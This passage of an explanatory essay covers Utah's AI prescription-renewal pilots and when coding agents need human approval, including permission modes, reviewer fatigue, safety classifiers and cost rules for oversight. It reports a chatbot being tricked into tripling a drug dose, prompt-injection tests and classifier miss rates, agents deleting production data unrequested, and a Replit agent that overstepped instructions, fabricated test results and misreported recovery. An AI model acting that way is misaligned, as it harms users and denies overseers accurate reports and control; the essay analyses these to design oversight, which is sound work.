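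The 97% figure favors the system because the second doctor saw only cases to which the first had objected, and might have raised new objections to the approved ones. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a fairer comparison, showing that the reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a recent heart attack, the doctor reading its summary might not know to ask either. Utah has started an independent review, which would be most useful if some reviewers took the patient's history themselves.

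In July the company expected to move to fully automated prescription renewals soon, but in October a doctor still had to approve every one, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Headlines had announced months earlier that an AI was prescribing alone.

### The doctors' objections

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme, which they had learned of only after it began. The board argued that each renewal requires a new review of the dose, side effects and the patient's other drugs. Without contact with a doctor, it wrote, patients could "remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years" (quoted in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026). Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University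 of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that if a patient mentions a headache or a rash while renewing a prescription, for example, someone has to work out whether the drug caused it.

Utah refused to suspend the Doctronic programme because a doctor was still checking every prescription renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). This is a good answer for the first stage, but the board was mostly worried about the later stages.

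Some objections led to changes. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide from the list, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause fatal rhythms in people with damaged hearts. For three drugs that prevent clots, it proposed that patients answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results. By November the state had dropped two drugs from the list.

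The memo also dealt with medical records, since Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but not conditions such as failing kidneys. The office considered requiring either access to the patient's full record or a free video visit. It decided against this because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and instead proposed that Doctronic recommend these options and record why patients decline them. The office also relied partly on the fact that a doctor still reviews every renewal, so it should reconsider before the second stage, when that safeguard becomes weaker.

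Security researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication. Utah's version has separate safeguards and isn't allowed to change doses.

Liability is also unsettled. The agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance. But Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed deleting the waiver and not applying the cap. It also promised not to discipline doctors merely because their names appear on the system's renewals, so the company may be the only party a patient can hold responsible. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, points out in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't yet decided whether the company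 has the same responsibility as a doctor.

IDx-DR needed the FDA's authorisation, whereas Doctronic operates under a state waiver. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, and that some experts believe the company needed it. Doctronic regards its system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

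### Compared with what?

The board compares the system with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every renewal, but many real renewals get less attention. In its memo, the state describes clinicians working through queues of requests with limited individual review, and telehealth doctors renewing drugs for patients they have never met. Requiring perfection would rule out much of ordinary medicine. But the state concedes that emergency doctors can examine a patient, that a local pharmacist may know the patient, and that full records matter most for the long-term illnesses Doctronic handles.

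Doctronic's founders prefer a third comparison, with patients who get no renewal. They cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. It covers every reason for missing a drug, including cost, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Utah had no robust evidence of benefits when it published its early status page, because it planned to measure most of them later.

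The right baseline is a mixture, since some users would otherwise see a doctor and others would go without. Let a be the rate of serious harm when the system renews a drug, d the rate when a doctor does, and n the rate when nobody does. If a share s of users would otherwise go without, the programme reduces harm when

a < (1 − s)d + sn

Suppose the rates of harm per 10,000 patients are 3 with the system, 1 with a doctor and 20 with no renewal. The programme then reduces harm if s, the share of patients who would otherwise get no renewal, is above 2/19, or about 11%, even though the system's rate of harm is three times a doctor's.

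Whether an AI system should renew prescriptions without a doctor's review depends on the drug. A patient who misses a blood thinner may have a stroke, while one who misses an allergy pill will sneeze. Blood thinners are also more dangerous to renew wrongly, so the patients who would benefit most also face the most risk. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval.

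A better baseline than any of these for the decision to end the doctors' review is the first stage, in which patients can apply from home at any hour and a doctor checks the result. Ending the check saves some waiting and the doctor's time. If a review takes three minutes and a doctor costs $150 an hour, it adds $7.50 to a renewal for which Doctronic charged $4 at launch. Patients who can't get an appointment might gladly pay that, and the state could subsidise it for those who can't afford to. Missed renewals are therefore a much stronger argument for the programme than for removing the doctor.

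### The next pilots

In October Utah approved further pilots with terms closer to those that made IDx-DR defensible. An app from Nolla Health can write first-time prescriptions, but only for mild to moderate acne and from a list of eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and those for the next 400 in weekly reviews afterwards. Doctors then check at least 10% each month. Even if the first 100 cases contain no errors, the error rate could still be 3%, but the likely harm is dry or peeling skin, so a shorter trial is reasonable. Nolla met the medical board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

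August AI will renew existing prescriptions, as Doctronic does. It will start with the lower-risk drugs on a list of about 148, and outside evaluators will assess it, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. August AI also needs regulators' written approval before reducing human oversight. Utah's arrangement with August AI is therefore narrower in scope than the one with Doctronic, handles high-harm drugs better and has a more independent trial period. It also keeps the route back to a doctor.

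It would help most now to fix in advance how many clean reviews a system needs for each group of drugs before it can renew them alone. For example, the state could require a few hundred for allergy pills but 3,000 for blood thinners, enough to show that the rate of serious errors is below about 0.1%. If too few patients request a drug to reach its target, a doctor would keep checking each renewal.

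## Coding agents: which actions need a person's approval

Utah could decide drug by drug when a doctor should check a renewal. A coding agent may edit files, install software, delete data and publish code within a single task, so its users have to decide for each action whether a person must approve it. An overall score for the agent isn't enough to decide this, because an agent that is very good at editing files can still be a poor choice to hold the password to a live database.

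### From approving every action to unattended runs

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before every file change and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who tired of this could confine the agent to a sandbox, which takes effort to set up and maintain, or turn off the prompts.

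Auto mode is a compromise in which a classifier checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In October the company said it would extend this to most of its other apps.

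| Setting in Claude Code | Who checks an action before it runs |
| --- | --- |
| Manual approval | The user |
| Allow rules | Nobody, if the command matches a rule the user has written; otherwise the user |
| Auto mode | A classifier, then the user after repeated blocks |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody |

OpenAI's Codex has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode, which roughly correspond to the last two rows. In auto mode, a classifier checks every action. The classifier, like the monitor on GPT-6 Astra, is software, so an agent that someone leaves running in this mode has no human supervision.

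Both companies still reserve some actions for people. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own forbidden actions. Anthropic also recommends, but does not require, that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems customers rely on.

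The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety priorities, describes similar limits that OpenAI set for Operator, an agent that uses websites (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines the riskiest tasks.

### How much autonomy users allow

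Experienced users let the agent do more by itself. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed usage from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let all actions be approved automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

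Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. Someone who approves every step can reject a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions would rise anyway once people stopped approving each step. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing context or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give Claude harder tasks, which need more help.

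The study also covered 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. That share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude made all these classifications, and manual checks showed that it sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so 73% is probably too high.

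A narrower rule that requires approval only for irreversible actions might work. At the 0.8% rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones, few enough for a person to read before approving. But software would have to pick out the right four, and the share may differ for coding, which made up only about half of the sample.

### When approval becomes a formality

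Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Most of the commands are safe and people should approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The 39% rejection rate for plans Claude presents for approval is more informative, because it shows that users object when they have something substantial to judge. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste more than safety.

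Anthropic then tested people's attention directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to work in a specially built coding environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it wanted to make auto mode the default. But the decline within sessions is hard to explain by low stakes alone, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

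Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent weakens a person's ability to oversee it. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, and the user also has a job to finish. Routine approvals encourage quick, automatic judgments, and people find it hard to switch to careful reasoning when a dangerous command appears. Safety drivers in robotaxis had similar lapses of attention. Over time, developers who write less code may also lose the skill to spot mistakes.

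The position paper proposes fewer interruptions at better-chosen moments, displays that help a user catch up on what the agent has been doing, training to recognise fatigue, and rotation of reviewers. These are sensible ideas from research on automation, but the paper did not test them on coding agents.

Anthropic concludes instead that regulators should not require approval of every action, and that what matters is whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene. The evidence on fatigue supports the first point, but the second is harder to reconcile with overnight runs, which Anthropic also promotes. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents work on research overnight and return pull requests (proposed changes to the code) by morning. Someone must accept each change before it enters the main code, so a person still makes the decision that matters, provided that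 the agent could only propose changes during the night.

### Automated review and its errors

Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), many more than the testers caught. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two caught a command, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
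| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Asking a person about every command therefore adds almost nothing to the classifier, at least when the person is as inattentive as these testers were. The table doesn't show how well a person would do if they had to approve only a few important actions.

The classifier still missed one clearly dangerous command in nine, and it also had trouble with subtler ones. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and others that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

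For ordinary work, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, Claude had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, it had done so in 2.4% of flagged sessions. Users chose their own mode, though, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

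Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test agents with material that contained hidden malicious instructions. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19% of attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.8% in Auto-review, so automated review cut successful attacks by about two-thirds. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the models' own resistance stopped nearly all of the attacks in this test.

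Users who get too many false alarms will switch the classifier off. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but its announcement doesn't give the share of blocks that were mistaken.

Even an imperfect classifier may improve on the permission settings people had chosen for themselves. By June, half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written allow rules for shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, which is close to letting it do anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

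### Which actions to check

Published criteria for when to involve a person overlap a good deal. Bengio and colleagues cite a Singapore government framework with four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. For a coding agent, the need for approval depends mostly on three properties of the action.

Whether an action needs a person's approval depends partly on **whether someone can undo it**. Developers can reverse a change to code kept under version control, software that stores earlier versions, but they can't recall an email. The same command can be reversible in one situation and not in another. Discarding recent edits loses work permanently only if no saved copy exists, so before such a command runs, Anthropic now shows its classifier whether there is unsaved work.

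The need for approval depends partly on **whether someone can check the result**. Automated tests can show within minutes that a change broke an existing function. It is much harder to tell whether a report on thousands of log entries left out an important one. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers tend to assume code is correct once it passes its tests, although passing shows only that the code works in the cases tested.

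**How far the harm can spread.** Stopping one job is routine, but in one Anthropic session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

These properties need to be considered together, as in the following examples.

| Action | Check the result? | Undo it? | Reach | Reasonable rule |
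| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit code on a separate copy | Yes, with tests and a later review | Yes | One project | Let the agent act |
| Delete rows from a live database | Partly | Only from a recent backup | Every customer | Ask a person |
| Publish private code | Yes, but too late | No | Anyone online | Forbid |

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, recommend writing down three such tiers before building an agent. In their example, a code-review tool may read changes and run analysis by itself, and may draft comments for a developer to accept. It must never merge changes into the main code or alter the system that releases them.

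They also list conditions that rule an agent out, however attractive it looks otherwise:

- A fixed sequence of steps already does the job adequately.
- Nobody can verify the outcome.
- The actions are irreversible or high-stakes.
- The design uses several agents because it looks neat, without a demonstrated gain.

Taken literally, the condition on irreversible and high-stakes actions is too strict. The paper approves an agent that helps discharge hospital patients, which is clearly high-stakes work, because clinicians must sign off and the agent may not sign discharge orders. The condition makes more sense if it covers only what an agent could do without approval.

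By contrast, they reject an agent for the code-review job. The steps are predictable, so a program that calls a model to comment on each change would be enough, and the model would need no power to act. This removes most of the approval problem, but a team that starts by choosing an agent may never consider that option.

### A capable agent that stays under supervision

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil rate an agent's capability, from C1 to C5, separately from the autonomy it is allowed, from A1 to A5. Capability sets the highest feasible level of autonomy, and reviewers lower the level until the risk is acceptable. Developers often describe autonomy instead as something an agent has, so that a better agent naturally gets more of it.

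| Allowed level | What the person does |
| --- | --- |
| A1 | Calls the agent for one small task at a time |
| A2 | Decides and acts, using the agent's advice |
| A3 | Supervises while the agent acts, and approves actions that can't easily be reversed |
| A4 | Sets the goal and limits, then leaves the agent to work |
| A5 | Sets policies under which the agent makes decisions |

The main case is a system of agents that repairs gaps in drilling data. When someone asks it to "find and fix data gaps", it locates them, reads the logs to diagnose the cause and starts a job to fill in the missing data. This puts it at C4, so A4 was technically possible, but the company allows only A3 because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt data that depends on the results. A person monitors the outcomes and approves consequential actions.

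The paper justifies A3, rather than an even lower level, on the grounds that staff can check the repaired data against a reliable source and reverse the repairs. But it also warns that a bad repair could reduce data quality without anyone noticing. How reversible a repair is therefore depends on how good the monitoring is. If nobody notices the error for a month, other teams will have built on the bad data, and restoring the original table won't undo their decisions.

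A second system advises engineers on oil wells. It could act under supervision, but the company restricts it to advice. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source, and an engineer can't easily remove the wrong equipment once it is down a well.

The framework makes it harder to argue that an agent should have more freedom just because it has improved. It doesn't set how much risk is acceptable, which the company decides using its existing questionnaires. Two companies could therefore use the framework's levels and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

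### Earning more freedom

Whether an action needs approval can also depend on the agent's record. Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They don't specify how long the record should be.

By the 3/n rule, an agent needs about 3,000 actions without an error to show that its error rate is below one in 1,000. A busy agent may edit 3,000 files in a few weeks, but it may never delete 3,000 databases. Editing files without errors is little evidence that an agent can delete databases safely, so each kind of action needs its own record, as each class of drug does in Utah. For rare and dangerous actions, there may never be enough evidence to let an agent act without approval.

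An agent's good record should also count for less after a recent mistake. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studied errors in recorded sessions of coding agents. It found that a statistical model predicted later errors better when it took earlier ones into account, and the same was true on a second set of agent tasks. The evidence is exploratory, since the test on coding sessions had only 52 errors and the paper describes its labels as provisional. But there is a simple way one error could lead to another, since an agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then rely on the misleading result.

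In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It had already fabricated data and test results, and after the deletion it wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Tightening its permissions after the first fabrication might have prevented the deletion. The false report about recovery is also a reason not to let an agent judge whether its actions are reversible.

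Because errors cluster, 3,000 clean actions from a few smooth sessions are also weaker evidence than the same number spread across many projects.

### What a review is worth

A simple rule helps to decide whether a check is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that an action is a harmful error, L the loss if it goes through, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches and c the cost of one review. Review pays when

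d × p × L > c

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is a harmful error, that each error costs $10,000 and that reviewers catch half of them. A review is then worth up to 0.5 × 0.001 × $10,000 = $5 per action. If tired reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors, a review is worth up to $1. At $90 an hour, $5 pays for 200 seconds of a reviewer's time, and $1 pays for 40 seconds.

Used alone, the rule can mislead, because it can seem to favor dropping the check just when the agent's actions have become more dangerous. As reviewers tire, the value of the check falls from $5 to $1, while the expected loss that gets past them rises from $5 to $9 per action. The choice should therefore include a third option, forbidding the action.

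Let v be the advantage of having the agent do the job over the next-best way of doing it. If v is $8 and a review costs $2, the options compare as follows.

| Option | Attentive reviewers (d = 0.5) | Tired reviewers (d = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow with review | $8 − $2 − $5 = $1 | $8 − $2 − $9 = −$3 |
| Allow without review | $8 − $10 = −$2 | $8 − $10 = −$2 |
| Forbid | $0 | $0 |

Allowing the action and checking it is best when reviewers are attentive. When they are tired, forbidding the action is best, and allowing it without a check is slightly better than allowing it with one. A company can also reduce L by giving the agent a copy of the data, or raise d by asking reviewers about fewer actions.

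The same rule can be applied to the results of Anthropic's experiment. If each error costs $10,000, a classifier that catches 89% of errors is worth $8.90 per action, and a person who catches 13.6% is worth $1.36. Adding that person to the classifier catches another 0.57% of errors, worth about six cents per action. If an error would cost $10 million, the same improvement is worth about $57, enough to pay for a careful review. This supports Anthropic's advice to keep a person involved in high-stakes production changes while leaving most other actions to the classifier.

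The result depends heavily on p and L, and nobody knows either very well for rare disasters. The person who decides whether to review a command may also not bear the loss. A developer can save a minute by approving a command unread, but customers are harmed if it deletes their records. An employer should therefore set the rule for actions that can harm outsiders, rather than let each user decide.

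### Testing an oversight policy

A company can also measure how much human review an agent needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this from the data company Scale AI. The method searches for the cheapest oversight policy that meets a required level of reliability, then tests that policy on new cases. A company can add a risk limit, such as a maximum chance of a severe error, to reject policies that perform well on average but allow severe errors too often.

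They tried it on 750 audits of medical records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence score, and the method then had three steps:

1. On half of the cases, the researchers tried different confidence cut-offs. Above the cut-off, the agent's answer stood. Below it, the case went to a person.
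2. They chose the cut-off that needed the least review while beating the target by five percentage points.
3. They froze the cut-off and applied it to the other half. The policy passed only if the lower 95% bound on its reliability reached the target.

If the agent keeps a share k of the cases and gets a share a of them right, and reviewers get a share h of the rest right, the reliability of the whole system is

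k × a + (1 − k) × h

Claude Sonnet 5 kept 70.4% of the held-out cases, got about 83.8% of those right, and left the other 29.6% to reviewers. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 85.6%, with a lower bound of 82.6%, so the policy met the 76% target.

Without help, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed review in 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence scores were better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. For supervision, confidence scores that flag likely errors can matter more than slightly higher accuracy.

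The GLM-5.2 policy failed the held-out test. It needed review in only 10.9% of cases and reached an estimated 76.2%, just above the target, but its lower bound was below the target at 72.5%. Across all the targets tested, 95% of policies passed with the five-point margin and only 46% passed without it.

The study's weak point is that it assumes reviewers are right 90% of the time without measuring it. Sonnet 5's policy would still meet the target if they were right in 67.7% of the cases they received, while GPT-5.4's would need 80.5%. But if reviewers approved whatever the agent had written, the system would be no more reliable than the agent alone, which for Sonnet 5 is about 72.5%, below the target. A company that uses this method should therefore test its reviewers too, for instance by planting known errors among the cases they receive.

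Coding agents are harder to test in this way than medical audits. In the audits, a person saw only the finished answer, so the researchers could replay the same recorded runs with many cut-offs. If a person rejects a coding agent's command halfway through a task, the agent does something different next, so the company has to run or simulate the task again for every policy it wants to compare. A test of this size also can't rule out rare errors. Even if 375 held-out cases produced no serious errors, the true rate could still be about 0.8%. That may be low enough for deciding which routine code changes need a reviewer, but it is far too high for an agent that can delete customer records.
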